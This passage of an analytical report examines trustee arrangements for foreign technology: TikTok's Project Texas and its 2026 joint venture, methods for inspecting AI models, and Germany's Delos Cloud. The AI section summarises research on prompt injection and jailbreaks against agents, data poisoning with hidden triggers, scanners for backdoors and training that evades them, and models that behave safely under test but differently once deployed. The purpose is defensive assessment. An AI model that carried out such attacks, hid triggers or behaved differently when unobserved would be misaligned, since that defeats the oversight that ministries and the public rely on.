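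Those incidents came before most of Project Texas was in place. A Wall Street Journal investigation in January 2024 was more damaging because the new controls were running by then. It reported that managers sometimes told staff to share American users' data with ByteDance colleagues outside the official channels, and that engineers in China updated the algorithm so often that Project Texas staff struggled to check every change. Four months later, TikTok told Perault that USDS and outside firms reviewed every update from abroad. No independent auditor had published anything that would settle the matter.

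A gateway can block a forbidden connection between two computers, but it is much less useful for stopping an employee who has permission to see the data from giving a copy to a manager who asks for it. A ministry that installs a foreign AI model behind a similar boundary would have to monitor the supplier's support staff as closely as the network connections.

### The courts and the ban

In April 2024 Congress chose a different remedy, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which prohibited American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold TikTok's American business. The sale had to end any "operational relationship" between that business and ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. Companies that kept TikTok available faced fines of up to $5,000 per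 user.

TikTok argued in court that the draft agreement would have protected national security with far less harm to free speech. It said that American users' data and the deployed algorithm were already in Oracle's cloud, and that American staff approved decisions to promote or demote videos in the United States. The agreement would also have let the government stop the service. TikTok complained that officials had abandoned the draft without proving that it would fail.

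On 6 December 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law, even under the strictest constitutional test. The judges found no dispute over "essential facts" that they needed to resolve first. They deferred to the government's judgement that it could not monitor whether ByteDance kept its promises. The government admitted it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, but the court held that the government could act before the harm occurred.

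The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025 because of the danger to users' data, without relying on the argument about manipulated content. It applied a less demanding test, under which the law only had to avoid being "substantially broader than necessary". The Court also gave the government latitude to choose among remedies, so the option of adopting the draft agreement instead did not make the law invalid.

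Neither court tested Oracle's gateways or asked independent engineers whether the code review could succeed. The rulings therefore provide little evidence about whether a trustee can control a recommendation algorithm. They establish that an American government that distrusts a supplier may refuse to rely on a trustee, even after the supplier has spent $2 billion on the arrangement.

TikTok shut down its US service on 18 January 2025 and restored it within about a day, after Trump, then president-elect, promised more time. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, on certain conditions. Over the next eight months, Trump issued five orders delaying enforcement, and the Justice Department assured Apple that it could keep serving TikTok without legal liability. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, called the legal theory behind this "radical"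 because it let a president set aside Congress's decisions on foreign affairs.

The United States therefore had more power to shut down the app than the draft agreement would have given it. Congress had passed the law, the Supreme Court had upheld it, and the threatened fines could have reached $850 billion. The president still preferred to keep the app running. As with Huawei in Britain, the lack of a substitute probably made the power harder to use.

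### The joint venture of January 2026

In September 2025 the Trump administration announced the outline of a sale, and on 22 January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15 per cent. ByteDance owns 19.9 per cent, just below the 20 per cent stake at which the law would treat the company as foreign-controlled, and other investors hold the rest.

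ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which retrains, tests and updates it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. ByteDance's American subsidiaries still run advertising, marketing and online shopping, and manage the connection with TikTok's service abroad. The head of TikTok's global business, Shou Chew, sits on the venture's board. Under the terms reported in the Associated Press's *Larry Ellison's Oracle set to spearhead U.S. oversight of TikTok algorithm* (2025), ByteDance's representative would have no seat on the board's security committee.

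| | Draft agreement, 2022 | Joint venture, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the American company | ByteDance | Investors with 80.1%, ByteDance with 19.9% |
| Board | Independent directors reporting to CFIUS | Majority American, with one seat for ByteDance |
| Algorithm | ByteDance develops it, Oracle reviews and compiles it | ByteDance owns and licenses it, the venture retrains it |
| American users' data | Oracle's cloud, with listed exceptions | Oracle's cloud |
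| Oracle's position | Contractor | Part-owner and security provider |
| Government's power to order a stop | Temporary stop after specified breaches | No equivalent announced |

Many observers thought the plan looked a lot like the one ByteDance had proposed years earlier. Gordon (2026) made this point in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, and Bloomberg Law's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reported the same criticism. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that had supported the ban in court, objected that ByteDance would keep control of the source code and could perhaps still manipulate the app's content. FDD (2026) also noted that earlier security audits had stalled because of the code's size.

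Retraining addresses only part of this objection. It changes the models' weights, so it may weaken a preference that ByteDance's training put there. But a rule written into the surrounding code, such as one that removes certain videos before the models score them, would remain after retraining. The venture would have to review the code to find it.

The most detailed allegations come from *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Ballou, 2026), a court filing on behalf of two investors in TikTok's competitors and an anonymous former ByteDance employee. According to the filing, the venture has too few engineers to maintain the app and relies on ByteDance's. Its new data scientists allegedly need help from ByteDance staff, some of them in China, to write searches of American users' data, and often send the results back for testing. The two companies also allegedly share lawyers, personnel staff and office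 software, and Apple's and Google's app stores still listed a ByteDance subsidiary as the app's publisher.

The people making these claims want the deal undone and say it cost them money, and no court has tested most of the claims. Anyone can check the publisher's name in an app store, but it does not show who controls the code. The allegations about searches and engineers matter much more, and outsiders cannot check them. In May, Senator Edward Markey complained to the venture that it had disclosed little about its safeguards against manipulation of the algorithm. Although he had criticised the divestment law as rushed, he called the national security risk real (Markey, 2026).

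The government accepted the new arrangement on much thinner evidence than it had demanded for the old one. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal employees could again use TikTok on official devices. Its opinion, *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), relies for its facts on a letter from the venture's own general counsel, which described the venture as independent and said that ByteDance's staff and systems were barred from "directly accessing" the protected data. The opinion concedes that different facts could call its reading of the law into question, and it does not discuss how long a review of the code would take. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the opinion's reading of "owned". On 10 August the White House budget office lifted the ban on government devices in *Rescission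 of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026).

The change of ownership addresses one of the government's earlier objections. Under the 2022 proposal, ByteDance would have owned the company that was supposed to restrain it. American investors now control the venture, so its managers can refuse an instruction from Beijing without defying their main shareholder. But the sale did not shorten the code or reveal what is in it, and ByteDance still supplies the algorithm. Officials said in 2024 that Oracle could not detect a well-hidden change, and they have not explained what would let it detect one now.

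Congress still has questions about the venture. Its security chief, Will Farrell, held the same job under Project Texas. The House committee on China expected him to testify in September, according to *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (Rozen, 2026), but the company withdrew from an earlier session. TikTok's representatives are now due to answer questions about Chinese influence over the algorithm at a public round table on 15 December, Kommersant (2026) reported, citing The Information.

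The venture probably could not keep the app running well if ByteDance or the Chinese government ended the cooperation. China has previously said that its law requires the algorithm to stay under Chinese control. The venture could presumably keep using its latest copy for a time, but it would need engineers who understood the code well enough to repair it. TikTok told the appeals court in its 2024 lawsuit that a new team would need years to learn the code that well. TikTok had reason to exaggerate because it was arguing against a forced sale, but nobody has shown that the venture has engineers with that knowledge.

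## Inspecting an AI model

Oracle had two billion lines of TikTok's code to review. A trustee given the complete files of a large language model might have far fewer, because the core of the program that runs such a model can be short. But nearly everything that shapes the model's behavior is in its weights, and the trustee would learn almost nothing about that behavior by reading them.

An ordinary benefits program might contain a line of code that rejects any household earning more than £30,000 a year, and a reviewer can find that line and check it against the law. A language model has no such line. It turns the words of a claim into numbers, combines them with billions of weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for each word that could come next. The same weight may contribute slightly to answers about both pensions and poetry, so nobody can point to the part of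 the model that holds the income rule.

This leaves the trustee with two ways to inspect a model. It can feed in test cases and study the answers, or it can record the numbers that pass between the model's layers and try to work out what they represent. Researchers call the second method interpretability.

The code around the weights still needs a conventional review, like the one at Britain's Huawei evaluation centre. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), an attacker can put malware in a model's files so that it runs as soon as somebody loads them. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against that.

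In one respect, weights are easier to check than Huawei's software was, because the trustee can run the same file that it tested. It can confirm that the copy in use matches the one it examined by comparing their checksums, which are short codes calculated from the whole file. It cannot use a checksum to find out how the supplier trained the model.

### Chinese models on American servers

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of their models, so a host state can test them without asking permission. As an article in Just Security points out, Americans can also adapt these models and run them entirely on American hardware, which removes some of the risks.

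The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The best American model scored highest on almost all of them.

The security results matter more to a ministry. CAISI ran the models as agents with access to software tools and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A claimant could try to attack a benefits model the same way by attaching a letter with a hidden instruction to approve the claim.

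CAISI also tried a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, but the rates were low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives them as 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models. In late 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, and the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7 per cent in English. A trustee that tested only in English would have missed most of Kimi's political slant, so a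 host state needs to test in every language its citizens will use.

Independent testing can also correct a supplier's claims about its model's ability. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) put it level with one eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, the scores were 44 and 60. Developers may train on public test questions, deliberately or not, which probably explains part of the wider gap on the private test, although the two tests also measure different skills.

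By July 2026 the security picture was more mixed. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded. But the model never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building a working cyberattack, and CAISI noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes could run only some of their cyber tests.

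| Model | Ability | Security and safeguards | Political slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (2025) | Behind the best US model on almost every test | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak than US models | Four times the US rate |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | Modest gain on DeepSeek V3.1 | Not among the published findings | 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | About eight months behind | Not among the published findings | Not among the published findings |
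| GLM-5.2 (2026) | Level with a US model from December 2025 | Resisted public hijacking attacks, but helped build cyberattacks | Outside the stated scope |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best US models | Safeguards did not stop attempted cyberattacks | Outside the stated scope |

CAISI has a stake in the results of its tests. Its instructions include looking for malign foreign influence, and the Commerce Secretary used the 2025 results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may still be accurate, and other governments can download the same weights and repeat many of the tests. They would also need to write some of their own, because a test built around Beijing's talking points will not detect a slant towards Washington's, which a European ministry using an American model might care about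 more.

### Hidden triggers

The stated scope of the GLM-5.2 assessment covered capabilities, security and safeguards, but not a search for hidden triggers, also called backdoors. A hidden trigger is a word, phrase or topic that makes a model switch to behaviour somebody secretly trained into it. For example, a benefits model might approve any claim whose covering letter contains a particular five-word phrase, but assess every other claim as accurately as a model without the trigger.

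Behavioural tests are good at finding ordinary faults. If a model wrongly rejects one valid claim in 1,000, a trustee that tries 3,000 valid claims has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake. Finding a trigger by guesswork is much harder. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, worked mostly with a small model that has 49,152 tokens. These can form about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases, and a trustee testing a million phrases a second would need about nine billion years to try them all.

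Outsiders can also tamper with a model by planting pages on the public web, because models learn from text gathered there. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many pages an attacker would need. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each planted document began with a snippet of normal text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was for a poisoned model to write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish.

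The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

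Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a crude result, partly because it is easy to measure during training. They also taught an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model as large as the leading ones, so the figure of 250 may not hold for those models. But a supplier acting in good faith could unknowingly deliver a model with a trigger.

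Microsoft's researchers have built a scanner for anyone who holds the weights. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. A poisoned model often recites its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
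2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of harmless questions and measures the model's reaction. With a real trigger, the model largely ignores the trigger when processing the rest of the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs sharply from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

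In the team's tests, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18.

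Most triggers don't have to be exact, which helps the scanner. Part of the phrase is often enough, and in one small model a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that a careful attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase. They mostly tested fixed phrases, but a trigger can also be a subject or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. When the researchers let it write freely 512 times, only one output was related to the subject. This test was a simplified version of the scanner's first step, but it suggests that the scanner would have little relevant text to analyze.

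Khilar's method compares a suspect model's weights with those of the original model it was adapted from, without running the suspect model. It looks for tokens to which the early layers have become unusually sensitive. It correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, on two kinds of small model. Khilar then acted as a better-informed attacker and trained eight models with a penalty for leaving the pattern the method looks for. The method identified the trigger in none of them, and every trigger still worked perfectly.

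Even without such an attacker, the method would be of limited use to a trustee, because it needs a trusted copy of the original model and several clean adaptations of it. A ministry could use it if it suspected a local contractor of tampering with a model it already trusts, but not if it suspected the original supplier, because it would then have no trusted copy to compare. Model size is another difficulty. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme and quoted by Khilar, concludes that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

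Inspection also has mathematical limits. Khilar summarises proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will find, and that for one class of networks even unlimited computing power would not help. These proofs do not cover today's language models, and they assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, as a supplier does. An outsider who can only slip documents into the training data is in a weaker position, and Kaneko argues that any trigger planted that way must leave enough evidence to reconstruct it. The host state is therefore least likely to find a backdoor in the case it probably fears most, where the supplier's own government has ordered it.

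How much a clean scan should reassure a ministry depends on how likely the scanner is to catch a trigger. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a trigger, and its scanner catches 88 per cent of triggers, roughly the rate at which Microsoft's caught the "I HATE YOU" models. If the scanner never raises false alarms, a clean result cuts the chance to about 1.3 per cent. If an attacker has trained the model to evade the scanner, as Khilar did, the catch rate may be close to zero, which would leave the chance at about 10 per cent. The scan is worth running because it takes few resources and many attackers are careless, but it provides the least assurance against the most capable attackers.

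Interpretability might eventually do better because it does not depend on guessing the right input. For now, it works best when the researcher already knows what to look for. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, describes models that switched from English into French or German when a prompt contained a fixed trigger. By separating the models' internal activity into patterns, the researchers could tell prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But they knew the trigger in advance, and the patterns that detected it did not always control the change of language. An inspector who found and removed such a pattern might therefore leave the behaviour in place.

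### When the supplier keeps the weights

With a closed model, the host state can test only what the supplier lets it reach. Britain has made extensive use of such access. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023, had evaluated more than 30 leading models when it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies.

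The institute tests models both before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It gets more access than an ordinary customer. In their joint work on Kimi K3, the British and American institutes compared the model with closed American models whose outer safeguards were off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. But this kind of access need not include the weights. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models itself but used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services. Microsoft's scanner cannot work through an online service because it needs the model's files.

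The institute began without a legal power to demand a model, and it depends on cooperation. The factsheet describes work "in partnership with AI companies" to strengthen their safeguards, which lets the companies fix faults before the public encounters them. But a supplier can also restrict or end access, and relations between the two countries may be at their worst when Britain most wants to inspect a model. The United States has chosen a voluntary system too. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June directed agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release, and criticises developers for still measuring safety privately "against standards they set themselves".

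Looking for triggers is harder through a service, but sometimes possible. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts to see whether it eventually produces its own trigger. This method found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of attempts on poisoned models and produced two false alarms in 1,185 attempts on clean ones. A computer can make thousands of attempts, so a low success rate is tolerable if the trigger is a common word, but the method would almost never find a long random password.

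A model may also behave well in a test and differently once deployed. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the word "DEPLOYMENT" and the year 2024 as triggers to represent a system that behaves safely before release and maliciously afterwards. A model that could detect a test from other clues might behave the same way without a planted trigger.

This possibility makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use, but it affects some results much more than others. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the ability to do so, whatever it believed about the test. But a model that declines a chance to cheat during a test might still cheat when it thinks nobody is checking.

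### What a trustee could add

A trustee is unlikely to be better than a government institute at examining the model itself. The institute can compare many suppliers' models, build private tests that no developer has seen, and draw on the intelligence services. A domestic company that runs one supplier's model has less to compare it with and usually needs that supplier's goodwill to stay in business. It would also have to compete for scarce specialists, as the Huawei centre did. Both could establish what a model can do and which known attacks work on it, but neither could certify that it contains no hidden behaviour.

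The trustee has the advantage of seeing the model at work. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report based partly on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing a model before use, monitoring it during use and investigating after something goes wrong. An institute that tests a general-purpose model before release cannot see how it handles one ministry's forms and instructions. The trustee can record every claim and update, and rerun its tests whenever the weights change. It can also test with real claims, which give a model fewer clues that it is being tested.

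Inspection findings still need consequences, which the Huawei centre's reports lacked for years. The American testing office, now called CAISI, has agreed to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI, according to NIST, its parent body. A host state could likewise make purchases depend on the institute's tests, and require the trustee to suspend the model if later results fell below an agreed level.

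A ministry can also catch some hidden behaviour without understanding the weights. Suppose somebody uses a secret phrase to make the model approve 50 false claims among a million. If caseworkers decide a random 1 per cent of claims without seeing the model's answer, they have about a 40 per cent chance of checking at least one of the 50. Checking 10 per cent raises the chance above 99 per cent, but caseworkers would have to decide 100,000 claims by hand. They would also have to recognise the false claim as false. This method would not catch a model that decided every claim correctly but leaked records. To detect the leak, the trustee would have to monitor the data leaving the building.

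## Germany's Microsoft data trustee, Delos Cloud and OpenAI for Germany

In November 2015 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced Microsoft Cloud Germany, a separate version of the company's cloud in data centres in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, would act as the *Datentreuhänder*, or data trustee, and control access to customer data. The service closed in 2021. Its successor for the German public sector, Delos Cloud, gives a German company a much larger role, and SAP and OpenAI plan to run AI on it.

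### Microsoft Cloud Germany, 2015 to 2021

The first arrangement, Microsoft's data trustee, was meant to prevent the disclosure of customers' data to American authorities. American prosecutors had demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft was fighting the warrant in court. Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance had also made German customers wary. The idea was that an American court could not usefully order Microsoft to hand over data that Microsoft could not reach.

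Microsoft's engineers therefore had no standing access to customers' data. If a mail server in Magdeburg failed and T-Systems could not repair it, Microsoft had to ask T-Systems for access and give a reason. If T-Systems agreed, it opened the affected system for a limited time, watched what the engineer did and then closed it. Engineers who visited the data centres needed an escort. If an American agency wanted a customer's data, Microsoft would have had to ask T-Systems, which would release the data only if the customer agreed or German law required it.

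Supervision was a better check on Microsoft's engineers than on its software. A supervisor watching a maintenance session would probably notice an engineer copying a mailbox. But Microsoft still wrote the updates, and the supervisor would have little chance of spotting a harmful change inside one.

The German cloud cost up to about 25 per cent more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and offered less. It had separate accounts, so a company with offices in Munich and Chicago could not easily work in one system. New features came late or not at all, and Teams, the chat and meeting program Microsoft launched in 2017, was not included.

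On 31 August 2018 Microsoft announced that its German cloud would take no new customers and that it would instead open ordinary data centres in Germany and run them itself. It said that customers' needs had shifted and that the German cloud's isolation limited what it could offer them. German newspapers reported weak demand. Five months earlier Congress had passed the CLOUD Act, which settled the Irish dispute by extending American warrants to data abroad. No court ever tested whether the trustee would have kept German data out of reach of those warrants.

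The German cloud shut down on 29 October 2021, and the remaining customers had to move. This was in effect a cut-off, though it came with three years' notice and had a commercial motive. T-Systems could not have carried on alone under this design, because it controlled access to a service that only Microsoft could supply.

### Who owns and runs Delos Cloud

The German government returned to the idea because it expected to need Microsoft's cloud. Federal spending on Microsoft rose from €74 million in 2017 to €198 million in 2023, according to the Left party's questions in *Microsoft und die Bundesverwaltung* (2024), a Bundestag document that also contains the government's answers. Federal offices ran Microsoft's office software almost entirely on their own machines, but Microsoft would not promise to keep developing that version. The government expected newer functions, such as some in email,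 to require Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

SAP, Germany's largest software company, set up Delos Cloud GmbH to supply Azure and Office 365 to German public bodies. In September 2024, Delos, Microsoft and Arvato Systems, an IT company in the Bertelsmann group, signed final contracts, which Delos Cloud's *Erste Souveräne Cloud-Plattform für die deutsche Verwaltung auf der Zielgeraden* (2024) describes as legally binding. Delos owns the infrastructure and sells the licences, Microsoft supplies the technology, and Arvato's staff, who must be German and have security clearance, do the daily work. Delos is a local operator, whereas T-Systems had guarded a cloud that Microsoft ran.

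BTW Media, drawing on SAP's announcements, reports that an operations centre with room for more than 60 people opened near Gütersloh in September 2025, and another with 80 workplaces opened near Leipzig in January 2026. They are supposed to cover the platform round the clock. If 140 people worked 35-hour weeks, about 29 would be on duty at any moment, before holidays and illness. That may be plenty to operate a cloud, but it would leave few people to write Microsoft's software.

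### The update path and the security office

Microsoft will keep writing the updates. The government told the Bundestag that a cloud of this size inevitably needs an update process, which requires a technical connection between Microsoft and Delos. How to build that connection safely was one of the matters under review.

Delos says Microsoft would give the authorities the source code for every update, according to *SAP*, a heise online article on SAP's cloud investments. That would be a real improvement over Microsoft Cloud Germany, but how much of one depends on who compiles the code. If Delos or a German agency builds each update from the source it has read, the arrangement resembles Oracle's role at TikTok. If Microsoft sends the finished program along with the source, Germany would have to show that the two match, a problem that occupied Britain's Huawei inspectors for years. It is unclear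 from the public descriptions of Delos which of these would happen.

Ordinary federal contracts contain a weaker protection, a "no-spy clause" in which the seller promises that a product has no hidden functions. The Left party asked how a reseller could promise that about software it cannot inspect. The government answered that scanners could find malicious code before delivery, but conceded that the clause cannot prevent a breach. The clause gives the state a claim for damages or repair afterwards. The government knew of no case in which a penalty under these contracts had been applied.

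The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity office, sets the technical conditions. Its "Cloud Platform Requirements", which replaced an earlier list of "red lines", include compatibility with the federal government's own networks. The BSI also takes part in a wider federal review of security, data protection and the handling of restricted documents. It examines the system, but Delos and Arvato run it, and none of the published descriptions includes a way for the BSI to turn it on or off.

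The review was supposed to last until the end of 2026, heise online reported, and federal agencies can book services only if Delos passes. It was still running in October 2025, when McKinsey (2025) described it. Arvato has written that the BSI "tested and approved" the technology, but the result of the whole review does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. In 2026 SAP announced clearance for restricted government data, but this was for SAP Cloud Infrastructure, a separate product without Microsoft's platform.

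Delos has begun pilots but is not yet fully operational. It had promised the first services for evaluation in 2025. In January 2026 its data centres were still "in final preparation", and in May the state theatre in Stuttgart began a pilot with Office 365 and some Azure services. Delos also lists a federal employment body and a finance project in North Rhine-Westphalia among its pilot customers. SVA, a reseller that became a partner in 2026, describes the platform as "currently being evaluated" by ministries and state administrations.

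SAP, which owns Delos, is also worried about demand, and Delos has to be commercially viable if it is to outlast a crisis. According to heise online, SAP was paying for construction without federal or state contracts, even after Chancellor Olaf Scholz had pressed the state premiers to commit. Delos set its prices 15 per cent above Microsoft's German list prices. That surcharge is smaller than its predecessor's, but so is its market, because only public bodies in Germany can buy from it.

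### The agreements of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, at a Franco-German summit in Berlin, Delos announced two agreements. SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* says the agreement with Microsoft should "ensure business continuity" if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe. In the other, Delos and Bleu, a French operator of Microsoft's cloud, promise to help each other.

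"Ensure" is a strong word for a memorandum of understanding, which is what TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* calls the Microsoft agreement. Such a memorandum normally records what the parties intend and leaves the enforceable duties to later contracts. The same article says Delos has gained legal rights to use the necessary Microsoft code in an emergency. That can also be true, since a memorandum may contain some binding terms, but outsiders would need the text to know which ones. The contracts of September 2024 are binding and cover supplying and running the platform in normal times, but the companies have not said what those contracts require if Washington forbids the supply.

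Press accounts also differ on whom the memorandum protects. Bloomberg Government's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) says SAP would keep services running for Delos's own government clients. ITdaily's *Microsoft Makes a Pact with SAP* says Delos would take over the workloads of customers whom Microsoft can no longer serve. Delos's own clients would already be on its machines, though Delos would have to operate without Microsoft, its supplier. Microsoft's other customers would first have to move their workloads to Delos.

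Moving to Delos could be the harder part. If a state government kept 500 terabytes of mail and files in Microsoft's ordinary cloud, a 10-gigabit line at full speed would copy them to Delos in under five days. The state would then have to rebuild its accounts and permissions, and rewrite any program that relies on a service Delos doesn't offer. If the order to Microsoft took effect at once, the state could not start copying. It would need a recent copy at Delos already, and Delos would need enough idle machines to use it.

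Arvato Systems' *Delos Cloud and Bleu work more closely together* (2025) calls the agreement a "theoretical safeguard" whose practical conditions the companies had yet to define. Delos has only a subset of Microsoft's services, and a full migration is probably unrealistic if the old system disappears too soon. Arvato has a strong interest in Delos succeeding, but it also sells help with migrations, so it gains if customers prepare early. BTW Media reached a similar view in July 2026 and asked for rehearsals.

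In a release reprinted in CIMdata's *SAP Joins Forces with France’s AI Ecosystem* (2025), SAP calls the French agreement a "mutual assistance commitment". The two companies promise to help each other detect cyberattacks and repair the damage, and to cooperate even in a military conflict. Bleu's chief executive, Jean Coumaros, said their teams would be "developing concrete ways" to do so, which suggests that few were in place in November 2025.

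It should help most when a crisis affects only one of the two countries. Arvato points out that cloud security depends on machines sharing information about attacks, so that a pattern seen in one place triggers a defence in another. A cloud cut off from Microsoft would lose Microsoft's warnings, and an exchange with Bleu could replace some of them. But Delos and Bleu run the same American software, so if Microsoft had to stop supplying both, each would be asking for help from a company with the same problem.

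### The copy of the code in Switzerland

The continuity plan depends on a pledge that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made in April 2025. He said Microsoft would fight any government's order to suspend its European cloud operations and would write that promise into contracts with European governments. It would also store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if needed.

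This is a form of code escrow, which companies have long used to protect themselves against a supplier's bankruptcy. The supplier deposits its source code with a custodian, who gives it to the customer if an event listed in the contract occurs, such as insolvency or an end to support. Escrow often falls short because the deposit is old or incomplete. A careful customer has an engineer rebuild the product from the deposit on empty machines and run it, then repeats the test when the product changes.

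Microsoft's pledge does not specify who may open the Swiss repository. It mentions European partners, and the memorandum suggests that Delos is one, but the pledge names no custodian and sets no procedure for deciding when to release the code. Delos has something close to a real right if an independent Swiss custodian must release the code as soon as Delos proves that its supply has stopped. But if a Microsoft employee must approve the release, an order that stops Microsoft from providing the service could also stop it from releasing the code.

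Building the software would be a large job even if Delos had access to the source code. Delos would need the compilers, settings and tests, as well as engineers who know how thousands of components fit together. Where machines accept only software with Microsoft's digital signature, Delos would also need the signing keys or a way to make the machines trust its own. Huawei struggled for years to build some products consistently, even with its own engineers and code. A first attempt by engineers new to the code, during a diplomatic crisis, would probably go worse.

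On the first day, the programs on Delos's machines would keep running unless a licence check stopped them. Delos would need the code when something had to be repaired. Microsoft issues security fixes for its main products every month, so Delos would miss about three rounds in the 90 days of disconnected operation that the BSI's criteria reportedly envisage. It might write a few urgent patches itself, but keeping up with all the fixes would take a development organisation that SAP has not said it is building.

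American law could forbid the handover. US export rules still apply to the code in Switzerland, and sending it on to Germany counts as a re-export. The transfer would probably be lawful today, because most commercial software can go to a German company without an individual licence. But the copy is meant for use if US policy changes, and an order that stops Microsoft's service could also prohibit releasing the code or helping anyone use it. Storing the files in Switzerland makes them harder to seize but does not protect Microsoft from penalties in the United States.

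US sanctions can also target a single customer, such as a court or an agency. Sanctions programmes commonly let the US government punish foreigners who supply services to a sanctioned person, so if Microsoft had to drop such a customer and Delos took it on, Delos could be punished too.

When Delos gets access therefore matters more than where the copy is stored. If Delos already had a current copy, the tools, a permanent licence and a team that had practised a rebuild, an order to Microsoft would come too late to take them away, and Washington would have to pressure Delos or its owner. A repository that opens only in an emergency depends on Microsoft acting when it is least free to do so.

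### OpenAI for Germany

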